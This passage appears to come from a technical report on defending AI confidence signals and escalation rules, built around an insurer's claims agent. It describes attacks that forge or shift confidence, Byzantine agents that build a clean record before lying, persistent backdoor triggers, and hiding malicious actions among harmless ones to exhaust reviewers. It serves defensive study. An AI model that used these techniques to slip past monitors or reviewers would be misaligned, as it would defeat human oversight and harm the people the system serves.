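Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested this on groups of seven: four strong agents, two weak ones, and one that gave wrong answers with a confidence of 1.0. "Byzantine" is the usual term for members of a group that may behave in any way at all, including lying. One of the methods they tested comes from *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), which reports exceptional performance under extreme Byzantine conditions. Lee and colleagues object that the method trusts each agent to report its own confidence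 honestly. In their alternative, every agent scores the answers it receives and ignores what the senders claim about themselves. These are the results when all seven agents could communicate:

| Questions | Who supplies the confidence | Strong agents' accuracy, before and after | Weak agents' accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (100) | Sender | 81%, 50% | 23%, 49% |
| Maths (100) | Receiver | 81%, 78% | 26%, 34% |
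| Common sense (30) | Sender | 85%, 17% | 72%, 17% |
| Common sense (30) | Receiver | 83%, 82% | 77%, 80% |

On the common-sense questions, one dishonest agent in seven lowered the group's score by 68 points, which is far too large a fall to be noise even though each question is worth 3.3 points. On the maths questions, weak agents gained more when senders supplied the confidence scores, so receiver scoring has a drawback when most agents are honest and some need help. The two methods also differ in how agents filter and revise answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who supplies the score.

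### Weights from peers and past results

Receiver scoring works in rounds. Each agent scores its own answer and its neighbours' answers. Among the neighbours' answers that score below its own, it discards the lowest, up to F of them, then revises its answer using the rest. If no agent has more than F dishonest neighbours and the network is well enough connected, every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. A persuasive wrong answer can still get through because a high score doesn't guarantee that an answer is true. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, found that an insider trained to persuade stayed effective against existing defences for groups with dishonest members, though training the honest agents on such attacks largely removed the effect.

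The value of F is also a guess. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that the classical guarantees for such groups do not hold for language models. Those guarantees assume that behaviour is deterministic and verifiable and that the number of bad members is fixed and known. Language-model agents behave differently from run to run, their reasoning is hard to inspect, and one compromised agent may infect others.

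Another option is to weight agents by their past accuracy. In *Remember and Reweight*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) give each agent a memory of past debates. The agent looks up similar debates and scores each peer by how often that peer was right in them, giving more weight to the closest matches. It then labels a peer's answer as high confidence if the score is above 0.55 and low confidence if it is below 0.45. This method needs a reliable record of which past answers were right, from people, a verifier or running code. *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (2025) instead has agents rate one another's answer quality and trustworthiness in every round. Colluding agents could exploit this by rating each other highly.

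If the two dishonest agents in the insurer's vote have been right 40% of the time, weighting votes by record gives them 0.8 against 1.8, and the claim fails. But if they behaved well until now and were right 95% of the time, they total 1.9 and win. Jin and colleagues designed their method for honest agents that share a misconception, not for agents that build a good record on small claims to win a large one.

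### Checks for a buyer

A buyer who receives a fine-tuned model should ask which model the supplier started from. If that model is available, the buyer can run both on the same labelled cases and list those where the answers agree but the confidence differs by more than, say, 0.2. A word, postcode or garage that keeps appearing in the list may be a trigger and should be investigated. The comparison can find triggers that occur in ordinary customers' cases, but it will miss a secret string that only the attacker uses, because that string won't be in the buyer's data.

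When a provider declines to decide some cases, the outcomes of completed reviews are a useful test of its stated confidence. Suppose reviewers settle 50 of a district's deferred claims without seeing the agent's preferred answer, and agree with it on 47. If the stated confidence was 0.60, they would be expected to agree on about 30, and 47 is almost five standard errors above that. Applicants don't have these figures, so an integrator or regulator has to ask for them, broken down by group. If the provider offers a zero-knowledge audit instead, the buyer should find out who chose the reference cases, how many came from each group, whether the limit applies to each bin, and what evidence shows that the audited model is the one in use.

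A buyer who pays an agent should check who bears the cost of failure. Paying only for success isn't enough, because a bluff on a hard task still has a 15% chance of earning the fee. If the agent earns a fee f for success and pays a penalty k for failure, it expects to gain from a task when p × f > (1 − p) × k, where p is its chance of success. Setting k to 1.5 times f puts the break-even point at p = 0.60, the user's threshold. The buyer can also ask for confidence on the same tasks with no payment at stake and compare the two sets of reports, as Arghal and colleagues did. Delegating a small random share of the low-confidence tasks shows whether the agent understates its ability, which the buyer would otherwise not see.

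To test a group of agents, the integrator can add test agents one at a time, each always giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 1.0, until the group's decision changes. The number needed measures how many dishonest members the voting rule can tolerate. In a second run, the test agents should answer honestly for several hundred cases before they start to lie, because a rule that relies on past results may pass the first run and fail this one.

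## Choosing defences that make the signal harder to move

If a test shows that an attacker can move a confidence signal, the team can try to reduce the movement, or it can work out the largest possible movement and set the threshold to allow for it. Training the model on attacks reduces the movement, but it usually makes the model somewhat less accurate and doesn't guarantee protection against attacks the team hasn't tried. A proven limit on the movement does give a guarantee, but only for certain kinds of change to the input, and the extra margin in the threshold sends more cases to reviewers.

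### Training and rescaling against calibration attacks

During adversarial training, the developer attacks the model with altered examples and teaches it to answer them correctly. The standard version uses attacks that change the model's answer. Obadinma and colleagues also tried calibration attack adversarial training (CAAT), which uses attacks that raise or lower the model's confidence without changing its answer.

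Their other proposal, compression scaling, adjusts the confidence scores without changing the model. It divides the scores into bins and moves each bin into a higher, narrower range. They reason that a good model is usually accurate and confident, so attacks do most of their harm by lowering confidence. They also tested AAA, an existing defence that adjusts a model's output to hinder attackers who search by querying it.

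These are the results on CIFAR-100 against the maximum miscalibration attack. The attack doesn't change any answers, so each accuracy figure applies both before and after it.

| Defence | ResNet-50: accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | ViT: accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 | 93.5% | 0.064 | 0.616 |
| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 | 88.6% | 0.066 | 0.519 |
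| CAAT | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 | 92.2% | 0.026 | 0.537 |
| AAA | 88.0% | 0.038 | 0.225 | 93.8% | 0.106 | 0.200 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 | 93.8% | 0.044 | 0.137 |

Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by nine percentage points, and the model still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.43. At 10,000 cases a day, that drop in accuracy means about 900 more mistakes daily, even if nobody attacks. CAAT reduced accuracy less but also gave less protection.

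Compression scaling has the best figures after the attack, but ECE overstates its benefit. In the example of 100 decisions, the attack left the 90 right ones with a confidence of 0.50 and the ten wrong ones with 0.99. Suppose the insurer compresses the range from 0.50 to 1 into the range from 0.90 to 1. The right decisions now have a confidence of 0.90 and the wrong ones 0.998. The ECE falls from 0.549 to 0.19, but the wrong decisions still rank highest, and all 100 now pass the threshold of 0.80. The fraudulent claim also passes, because its confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.94. If the insurer raises the threshold to 0.96 to match the new scale, its decisions are exactly the same as before compression.

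Adversarial training can also leave a model badly calibrated before anyone attacks it. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained image classifiers under four confidence attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the attacks raised the ordinary classifier's ECE from 3.1% to at most 18.8%. The adversarially trained classifier had an ECE of 20.7% without any attack. Adversarial training helped more on ImageNet, a much larger set. For the smaller of two attack sizes, it reduced the worst ECE from 47.2% to 13.5%, although it raised the ECE without an attack from 3.7% to 9.0%. A team therefore has to measure ECE on its own data, both with and without an attack.

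### Proven limits on the movement

Let δ be the most that an allowed change to the input can move the confidence. The system should then accept a decision only if:

**c − δ ≥ γ**

If the system sees a confidence of 0.90 and δ is 0.10, the confidence before any tampering was at least 0.80.

The usual way to prove such a limit for a large model is randomized smoothing. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and uses the share of copies that produce an answer as its confidence in that answer. A small change to the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share cannot change much. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, give the formula. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker's change has length at most ε, a share of p can fall no lower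 than:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For an image, the length of a change is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. With ε/σ = 0.44, a share of 0.90 can fall to 0.80 and a share of 0.60 can fall to 0.43, so δ depends on the starting confidence. More noise tightens the limit but makes the input harder to recognise.

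Emde and colleagues used limits of this kind to bound calibration over a whole test set. Their work covers smoothed image classifiers and ℓ2 changes, not edited text or a comment planted on a web page. They give an exact bound for the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The score is worst when every right answer has its lowest possible confidence and every wrong one has its highest. For 100 decisions at 0.90 confidence, of which 90 are right, a δ of 0.10 lets an attacker raise the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.136.

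The worst ECE is harder to find, because a small change in confidence can move a prediction into another bin, where its error may cancel another error or add to it. Emde and colleagues search for the worst case numerically and call the result an approximate certificate. The search can miss the true worst case, so the real ECE under attack could be higher than the certificate. Their method found values up to about 0.2 higher than another search method did, so a team using only the other method could underestimate the ECE under attack by that much.

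The limits also weaken quickly as the allowed change grows. On CIFAR-10, for changes of length 0.05, the best models' answers provably stayed right on 83 to 86% of images, with a worst-case calibration error of 10.9%. For changes of length 1, those figures were 35 to 38% and 56.4%. Further training on calibration attacks lowered the two calibration errors to 10.0% and 47.1%, but on ImageNet the gains were only 1 to 2%.

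Zargarbashi and colleagues estimate that smoothing also takes a lot of compute, about 2,000 model runs per input, which would be 20 million runs a day for the insurer. They propose a test that needs fewer runs. It applies the full method to a few hundred unlabelled cases and uses the results to set a threshold for a single noisy run. On ImageNet, this test certified 56% of images with 51 runs each, and the full method certified 70% with 2,000.

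The test that needs less compute has a weaker guarantee. It sets a limit, such as 5% of all cases, on how often an attack changes the answer and the test still approves it. For the insurer, 5% is 500 claims a day. If 100 claims a day are fraudulent, the test could approve all of them and stay within that limit. Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that the error rate can exceed the limit within particular groups, and fraudsters are one such group.

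They also tested text classification, using RoBERTa, a small language model, to sort news articles into four topics. The full method could certify 89% of the articles against one edited token but only 15% against five. These certificates guarantee that the answer stays the same, but the confidence can still change, and a claimant can add whole paragraphs rather than a few tokens.

### What a margin costs the insurer

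With δ = 0.10, the insurer's threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.90. If 12% of its claims have a confidence between those values, the number deferred to reviewers rises from 1,000 to 2,200 a day, which is 700 more than the reviewers can handle.

The money is easier to justify than the staffing. At $40 each, the extra reviews cost $48,000 a day. If the agent is right on 85% of these claims and a mistake costs $200 on average, careful review prevents $36,000 of mistakes a day. The margin therefore has a net cost of about $12,000 a day, which is less than the loss from one fraudulent $20,000 claim.

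If the 1,200 claims are spread evenly between 0.80 and 0.90, the reviewers' 500 spare places allow a margin of only about 0.04. An attacker who can raise a claim's confidence by 0.10 could still get it through if it started at 0.75, but not at 0.70.

A margin also makes the overload attack easier. Before the change, an attacker who could lower confidence by 0.10 could make the agent defer only claims with confidence between 0.80 and 0.90. Now the same attacker can make it defer any claim with confidence below 1.00, which could include all 7,800 that the agent still decides alone. An insurer that adds a margin against fraud therefore needs enough spare capacity to review more than the 1,200 extra claims.

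### Conformal prediction and its coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. The insurer could use it like this:

1. Take 999 labelled claims that the agent did not train on. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the agent gave to the right decision.
2. For 98% coverage, find the 980th lowest score. Suppose it is 0.80.
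3. For each new claim, keep every decision with a score of at most 0.80, which means a probability of at least 0.20.
4. Act if one decision remains, and send the claim to a reviewer if both do.

With two possible decisions, this is almost the insurer's existing rule, because only one remains in the set when the confidence is above 0.80. But the threshold now guarantees that the set contains the right decision at least 98% of the time, so at most about 200 wrong decisions a day should take effect without review.

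The guarantee assumes that the new claim and the 999 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new claim's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it has a 98% chance of being among the lowest 980. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing the claim after the insurer has set the cut-off. The rank of a tampered claim depends on how far the attacker can move its score, rather than on a random draw.

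Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, restored the guarantee for ℓ2 changes of limited length. They average each score over noisy copies of the input, as in randomized smoothing, and apply Φ⁻¹ to the average. On that scale, a change of length ε can raise a score by at most ε/σ, so they raise the cut-off by the same amount:

Φ⁻¹(new cut-off) = Φ⁻¹(old cut-off) + ε/σ

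With ε/σ = 0.44, the set keeps any decision with a probability of at least 0.10, so the cut-off above which the insurer's agent acts alone rises from 0.80 to 0.90. This matches the earlier margin of 0.10 and produces the same 2,200 deferrals.

Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, found a flaw in the proof as people use it in practice. It requires the exact average over all possible noise, but a real system can average only N copies. Their correction allows for an error of

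b = √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

in both the calibration scores and the new score, where β is the accepted chance of a larger error. It also raises the coverage target by 2β. With β = 0.001, and leaving aside that small rise in the target, the insurer's rule changes as follows:

| Method | Agent acts alone above |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 0.80 |
| Gendler's margin | 0.90 |
| Corrected margin, 10,000 copies | 0.93 |
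| Corrected margin, 2,000 copies | 0.97 |
| Corrected margin, 200 copies | Never |

Similarly, in the tests on images, the corrected method often returned every possible label. Yan and colleagues reduced the problem by reshaping the scores so that few lie near the cut-off. Raising the cut-off then admits few extra answers. Together with a new training method, this made the sets up to 16.9 times smaller on ImageNet. With that reduction, a set that began with all 1,000 labels would still contain about 59.

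Later methods are mostly less demanding. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) needs only black-box access to the model, and *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs one noisy copy of each input. *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) accepts a weaker guarantee that covers only most of the changes drawn from a chosen distribution, so it suits random damage better than an attacker who searches for the exceptions. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) observes that the methods it reviews all work by bounding how far an adversary can shift the score. To set that bound, a team must be able to specify which changes an attacker may make.

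*Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by adjusting the cut-off as results arrive. Its method reaches the target coverage over a sequence of cases even if an adversary chooses them. This kind of adjustment needs the right answer for past cases, which the insurer learns for reviewed claims but seldom for fraudulent claims it has paid.

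### Conformal prediction on language models

For language models, the problem may come from the context rather than the question. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, set a cut-off for 90% coverage while four open models answered multiple-choice questions alone. When they added a fabricated conversation in which other agents all gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell to 73.9%. The standard correction for a changed mix of questions could not help, because the questions were the same.

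An attacker can hide the damage by targeting only a few questions. Hu and Su averaged the four models into one system and attacked only the 10% of questions on which it was least confident. The attacker didn't need to know any of the right answers. Coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, while overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%.

One repair, setting the cut-off using answers that the models gave under the same pressure, brought coverage back to 90.0%, but mainly by enlarging the sets. With the original cut-off and no attack, the system acted alone on 44.6% of questions. With the new cut-off and under attack, it acted alone on 3.6% and escalated the rest. The defender would also have to know in advance what kind of pressure to expect.

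Choosing a different model may help more. With a separate cut-off for each model, Gemma-2-9B kept its 90% coverage, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell to 61%. The larger Qwen2.5-32B was the most confident model before the attack, but its coverage fell to 63%, so neither size nor confidence protected it. How often a model abandoned right answers under pressure predicted its loss of coverage fairly well, with rank correlations of −0.89 and −0.71 in two groups of six models. A buyer can measure this before calibrating anything. However, all the models are small or several generations old, and although Gemma's coverage held on average, it fell to 71% on the questions just inside its cut-off.

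### Learning from rewards that an attacker may have changed

An agent that learns from rewards can be similarly vulnerable to false evidence. *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) considers an attacker who replaces the option the agent chose with another before it takes effect. In the insurer's case, the agent might call the pricing tool and get a worse tool instead. The log would then record the worse tool's genuine reward under the pricing tool's name.

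Their defence assumes that the attacker interferes in at most A rounds. It works out how far this could have distorted each option's average reward and adds that amount to the option's uncertainty bonus. For rewards between 0 and 1, a simplified version of UCB1 with this change gives each option a total of:

**average recorded reward + √(2 ln t / n) + A/n**

The last term is there because A false rewards among n can shift the average by at most A/n. It is also why the agent loses more when the attacker has a larger budget. Suppose one option is worse than the best by Δ. The attacker may have raised its recorded average by A/n, and the agent adds another A/n to be safe. Leaving aside random variation, the agent gives up on the option only when 2A/n is below Δ, which takes 2A/Δ tries. Each try loses Δ, so the total loss is about 2A. The loss compared with always choosing the best option is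 called regret. Liu and Lai proved that their own algorithm's regret grows no faster than the larger of log T and A.

With A = 60, the insurer's agent would answer from memory about 420 times in 10,000 rounds even without an attack, compared with 160 for ordinary UCB1. If the attacker used the whole budget to make memory look better, the agent would answer from memory about 655 times and lose roughly 200 in reward. That is much less than the 2,930 or so that ordinary UCB1 lost when an attacker altered some 60 rewards.

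This works only if A is small and the insurer knows it. At A = 1,500, the agent might need 10,000 tries to reject the worse option, as many as there are rounds. Someone who can write to the reward log isn't limited to a small A, so the insurer has to restrict access to the log before the algorithm can help.

### Combining several signals

A second signal helps if the attacker has to move both signals and needs a different edit for each. Suppose the insurer pays without review only when both signals are at least 0.80, and an edit has a 30% chance of raising a fraudulent claim's score over the threshold on each signal. The edit passes both tests 9% of the time if the chances are independent, but 30% of the time if whatever raises one signal also raises the other.

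Using independent signals defers more honest claims. If each signal alone would defer 10% of them, or about 1,000 a day, two signals that are low on the same claims still defer about 1,000, but two independent ones defer 19%, or about 1,900. Because either signal can defer a claim, an attacker who wants to overload the reviewers needs to lower only one.

Signals computed from the same model tend to fail together, because they draw on the same probabilities and the same input. The picture frame in *Forced Deferral*, for example, lowered all three signals tested, so averaging them would have helped little.

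Using several models doesn't solve this if they all read the same text or image. The attacks that Obadinma and colleagues aimed at ViT also worked on the average of ViT and ResNet-50. In Hu and Su's experiment, the averaged system lost more coverage on the questions just inside the cut-off than three of its four members did alone. All four had read the same false conversation, so their errors were in the same direction and averaging did not cancel them.

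For the insurer, a second model that reads the claim therefore protects less well than a signal based on something the claimant cannot edit, such as the insurer's own repair prices. The team can check how much a second signal adds by attacking only the first and recording how far the second moves. It should then repeat the search against both at once, since a real attacker would target both.

### Which defences have evidence behind them

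"Not tested" in the table means the studies behind a defence did not try it on a large language model. Other researchers may have done so.

| Threat | Defence | Result | Large language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small input change moves confidence | Certified limit with a margin, or robust conformal prediction | Guarantee for images and ℓ2 changes | Not tested; a small text classifier got limits for its answers only |
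| Calibration attack on right and wrong answers | Adversarial training | ResNet-50's ECE after attack fell from 0.61 to 0.43, with nine points less accuracy | Not tested |
| False messages from other agents | Recalibration under the same pressure | Coverage restored, but nearly every case escalated | Tested on small open models |
| Input that forces or prevents deferral | Text filters and image clean-up | Partial, and an adapted attack evaded a text filter | Tested |
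| Padding that inflates a quality score | Lowest step score instead of the mean | Fewer edits raised the score, but an empty promise still got full marks | Tested |
| False criticism | Written assessment before reading the criticism | Spoiled reports fell from 41 to 9 of 75 | Tested |
| Corrupted rewards | Corruption-tolerant bandit | Regret limited by the attacker's budget | Not tested |
| False position reports | Separate monitor of behaviour | Lower cost in simulation | Not tested |
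| Planted trigger | Clean fine-tuning, word filtering or pruning | Attack still worked 77 to 100% of the time | Tested, with little success |
| Provider that understates confidence | Calibration audit with proof of inference | Finds large gaps if the test data include the affected group | Not tested |
| Dishonest agent in a vote | Receivers score the answers themselves | Strong agents' accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points, not 31 to 68 | Tested with one dishonest agent in seven |

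## Limiting what the signal can decide and monitoring it in use

Most defences leave an attacker some room, and the certified margins hold only for small, well-defined changes to the input. A designer should therefore expect attackers to corrupt the confidence signal sometimes. Schneier and Raghavan argue in an essay on Schneier on Security that an AI system can't verify its own integrity, because the check runs on the same corrupted mechanism. For example, an agent that has read a false web page uses that page both to decide whether a claim is true and to judge how sure it is. Instead of relying on the agent to catch the problem, the designer can use ordinary code to limit in advance how much a corrupted signal can change.

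### Fixed rules around the signal

Suppose the insurer sends a claim to a reviewer if any one of three conditions holds:

**amount > $5,000, or c < 0.80, or a random draw selects the claim**

Only the middle condition uses the confidence, c. An attacker who raises c to 1 cancels that condition but leaves the other two, so the insurer treats the claim as it would if it had no confidence signal. In this design, confidence can add a check but never remove one. A later change could easily break this property. For example, if the insurer waived the $5,000 limit for claims with confidence above 0.99, an attacker could bypass the limit by forging a confidence above 0.99.

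The amount is a good basis for a fixed rule because a claimant who understates it receives less money. Google Chrome has similar rules for its built-in agent. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, that the agent may not visit until the user confirms. For purchases and messages, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause". This is weaker protection because it depends partly on a model detecting what it is about to do.

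In its automatic mode, the coding agent Claude Code also applies fixed rules first. According to Anthropic, its developer, tools that can't modify anything, such as file search, run without further checks. A classifier judges actions that no fixed rule has allowed. When a user turns on this mode, the software drops any earlier permission known to let the agent run arbitrary code, because such a permission would let actions bypass the classifier.

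Designers can also make an action easier to undo. If the insurer holds every payment to a new bank account for two days, a wrong approval that someone notices the next day costs nothing.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the scorer

In Chrome, one model reads web pages and proposes actions, and a second model, the User Alignment Critic, approves or vetoes each proposal. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web content, so an instruction hidden in a page can't reach it directly. The instruction may still influence the critic indirectly, because the first model has read the page and its proposal determines what the critic receives. Google Cloud describes the same component in Chrome's auto browse feature. Parker gives no figures for how often the critic stops an attack.

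The insurer could build a scorer that uses only the amount, the age of the policy, the number of earlier claims, the insurer's own repair prices and a type of damage that the claimant picks from a fixed list. A claimant could still lie about the damage but couldn't add text to persuade the scorer. This scorer would miss fraud that shows only in the wording or the photographs, so the insurer should use it alongside the agent's own confidence and let either one send a claim to review.

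### Caps on deferrals and spending

A cap limits the cost one person can impose on the system, even if every attack works. In the insurer's cascade, a call to the strong model costs 20 units, so a cap of three forced calls per policy each month limits the cost to 60 units. Attackers can get around a per-account cap by opening new accounts, so the cap should apply to something they have to pay for, such as a paid-up policy.

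A cap per user doesn't protect against a false web page that the agent reads while handling hundreds of honest claims. Limiting that attack requires a cap on each source. For example, the agent might stop reading any page that contributes to more than 20 deferrals in a day until someone has reviewed it.

The insurer also has to decide what happens to claims beyond the cap. If they take effect without review, a fraudster can use up the cap with junk claims and then file the real one. If the insurer holds them for review, the fraudster gains nothing, but an honest claimant who reaches the cap also has to wait.

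Modelling suggests that limiting the number of cases can protect reviewers for longer than improving supervision alone. In *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), combining a limit on submissions with a cost score delayed overload by a median of three years compared with stronger supervision alone. The advantage disappeared if the score's effect wore off within about six years, and all these results depend on assumed growth rates.

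### Every default helps some attacker

A system has to do something when confidence is low, and each choice benefits someone:

| Default when unsure | Who can exploit it |
|---|---|
| Send the case to a person | An extortionist or rival who wants a backlog, or a review firm paid per case |
| Call a stronger model | A user who wants that model for less, or a saboteur who wants to raise costs |
| Pay | A fraudster |
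| Refuse | A provider that wants to turn a group away without saying so |
| Wait | Anyone who gains from delay |

In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on judges, which are models that screen requests. One attack got seven harmful requests past a judge called Jev, but Jev's confidence was low on all seven, so a rule that sent low-confidence decisions to review would have caught them. However, another attack made three other judges hold back more harmless requests, raising the share from 9–12% to 19–31%.

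No single default is therefore safe for every case, but the insurer can choose one for each size of claim. If the agent is 70% confident that it should pay a $100 claim, the expected loss from paying is 0.3 × $100 = $30, which is less than the $40 cost of a review. For a $1,000 claim, the expected loss is $300, so a review is worthwhile. Paying small claims when the agent is unsure also stops anyone from using them to flood the reviewers.

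It does show fraudsters which claims are safe to fake. The insurer can limit the loss by capping payments made this way at $300 a year per policy. A ring with 100 policies could still collect $30,000 a year, and the insurer has to weigh that against what it saves on reviews.

### Whether agents escalate the right cases

Two 2026 studies measured how well language models decide when to involve a person. Neither included an attacker, so they tested reliability but did not directly test resistance to attack.

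DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, gave eight models decisions such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel. Each case included a sentence giving the accuracy of a simple forecasting rule for cases of that kind. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass it to a person. The accuracy at which a model was equally likely to do either ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to 91% or more for four others, and neither model size nor architecture predicted it. Given the insurer's costs, this threshold should be 80%. If the insurer let the model choose when to escalate, switching models could change the threshold a lot, even without an attacker.

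Telling Qwen3.5-9B that a mistake cost four times as much as an escalation raised the share of cases in which it made the right choice only slightly, from 62.0% to 63.9%. Letting it also reason at length raised the share to 78.8%. Fine-tuning it to read the stated accuracy and calculate the expected cost raised the share to almost 100%, even on a task it had not trained on.

The fine-tuned model follows the stated accuracy almost perfectly, so anyone who could write the sentence that states it could probably control the model's choice. When the researchers removed that sentence, the model invented accuracy figures and was right about 84% of the time.

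*Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, on 400 synthetic episodes, most of which contained missing, outdated, contradictory or late information. The models could answer, ask for clarification, decline or escalate. Even when a prompt listed these problems with the information and warned that missing an escalation does more harm than making an unnecessary one, the models missed between 32% and 97% of the required escalations.

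The cautionary prompt made one model, Gemma-3-4B, worse. It correctly escalated 52% of the cases that needed it, compared with 64% under a neutral prompt, because it more often asked for clarification instead. Adding a confidence threshold didn't help any of the five models.

A controller that also looked for warning phrases cut missed escalations to between 12 and 24%, but its three detectors depended on exact wording. Each recognised all ten of its test phrases but none of the ten paraphrases, such as "dyspnea" for "shortness of breath". One also wrongly detected a numb arm in "pharmacy, lot number", which contains the letters "arm" and "numb". Fraudsters can paraphrase too, so the insurer's fixed rules should depend on amounts and account changes rather than wording. One author wrote all the reference answers in this study, and no clinician checked them.

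### Whether people catch what reaches them

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But Hyrax, a website that covered Anthropic's data, reports a test in which people blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it makes the classifier, and claims reviewers have more time than people approving commands, so the insurer needs to measure its own reviewers.

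Asking a person to approve more of a system's risky actions can make the system less safe if the reviewer gets tired. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using a reviewer who is perfect at first and becomes less reliable after a set number of reviews. When that number was 25, 57% of dangerous actions got through if the reviewer saw every action, compared with 42% if the reviewer saw only 64% of actions.

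An attacker in the simulation could also hide one malicious action among harmless ones. If the system escalated 88% of routine actions, hiding it among 50 harmless ones gave the attacker a 40% chance of success. If the system escalated 26%, the attacker needed about 100 harmless actions to have any chance, and the chance reached its maximum of about 80% by 250. Escalating less therefore delays the attack but doesn't prevent it. These results depend on an assumed fatigue curve, and the people in the Claude Code test were far from perfect even when fresh.

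Attackers can also target the reviewers directly. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) analyse human oversight as if it were a computer system. Their study, *Secure human oversight of AI*, was led by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. They list threats including stolen logins, bribery, coercion and flooding the network so that staff can't intervene, and they warn that oversight without its own security could increase risk. If every claim above $5,000 goes to a reviewer, for instance, a fraudster has a reason to bribe one. The insurer can assign reviewers at random and require two for the largest claims.

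### Three designs for the claims agent

Whether self-monitoring makes the insurer safer depends on which designs are compared. In the first design, the agent has no confidence rule and decides every claim alone. The second uses only a confidence threshold of 0.80. The third adds fixed limits to that threshold. People review every claim above $5,000 and another 100 confident decisions chosen at random, but they never handle more than 1,500 claims a day.

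As before, the agent decides 500 of 10,000 claims wrongly, it has low confidence in 300 of those decisions, and a mistake costs $200 on average. Suppose 200 of the confident decisions concern claims above $5,000, and an unhurried reviewer catches every mistake. The table shows the combined daily cost of reviews and mistakes.

| Situation | No confidence rule | Plain rule | Rule plus fixed limits |
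|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | $100,000 | $80,000 | $91,000 |
| Five false $20,000 claims at confidence 0.70 | $200,000 | $80,000 | $91,000 |
| The same claims, tampered with to reach 0.85 | $200,000 | $180,000 | $91,000 |
| 1,000 right decisions pushed below 0.80 | $100,000 | $115,000 | $99,000, and 800 claims wait |
| Ranking scrambled | $100,000 | $130,000 | $139,000 |

Against fraud, the plain rule is never worse than having no rule. If the fraudster can manipulate the signal, the false claims pass, but they would also have passed without the rule.

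Attacks on the review queue or the ranking do more damage. In the fourth row, a flood makes reviewers under the plain rule check 2,000 claims in the time for 1,500, and they are assumed to miss a quarter of the mistakes they would normally catch. The flood raises the day's cost by $35,000, while the rule saves $20,000 on an ordinary day, so the rule still saves money overall if floods come on fewer than four days in seven. Scrambling the ranking makes review almost useless, and the third design then costs the most because it uses the most reviews.

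The fixed limits cost about $11,000 on an ordinary day. Fraudsters who know about them would keep each false claim just under $5,000, and five such claims would raise the cost to about $116,000, compared with $180,000 under the plain rule. Stopping one tampered $20,000 claim would cover the $11,000, even if the fraudster got $5,000 instead.

These figures depend heavily on how often the reviewers catch false claims. If they caught them as rarely as people caught dangerous commands in the Claude Code test, the five $20,000 claims would still cost about $86,000 under the fixed limits.

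Self-monitoring lowers the insurer's total risk as long as it adds to the existing checks. If the insurer used to have a person review every large claim and stopped because the agent's uncertainty signal seemed reliable, the risk goes up, because a tampered $20,000 claim that the reviewer would have read now goes through without review.

### What a guarantee for early stopping assumes

Some systems have a statistical guarantee that their stopping rule rarely does harm. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, study rules that interrupt a reasoning model, ask for a provisional answer and stop if it looks final. They call a question lost if the early answer is wrong but full reasoning would have answered it correctly.

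To certify a rule, a team counts its losses on a sample of labelled questions. A rule whose true loss rate is 5% has a 0.95ⁿ chance of losing none of n questions. This chance falls below 5% at n = 59, so even with no observed losses, the team needs at least 59 labelled questions to certify with 95% confidence that the rule loses at most 5% of questions.

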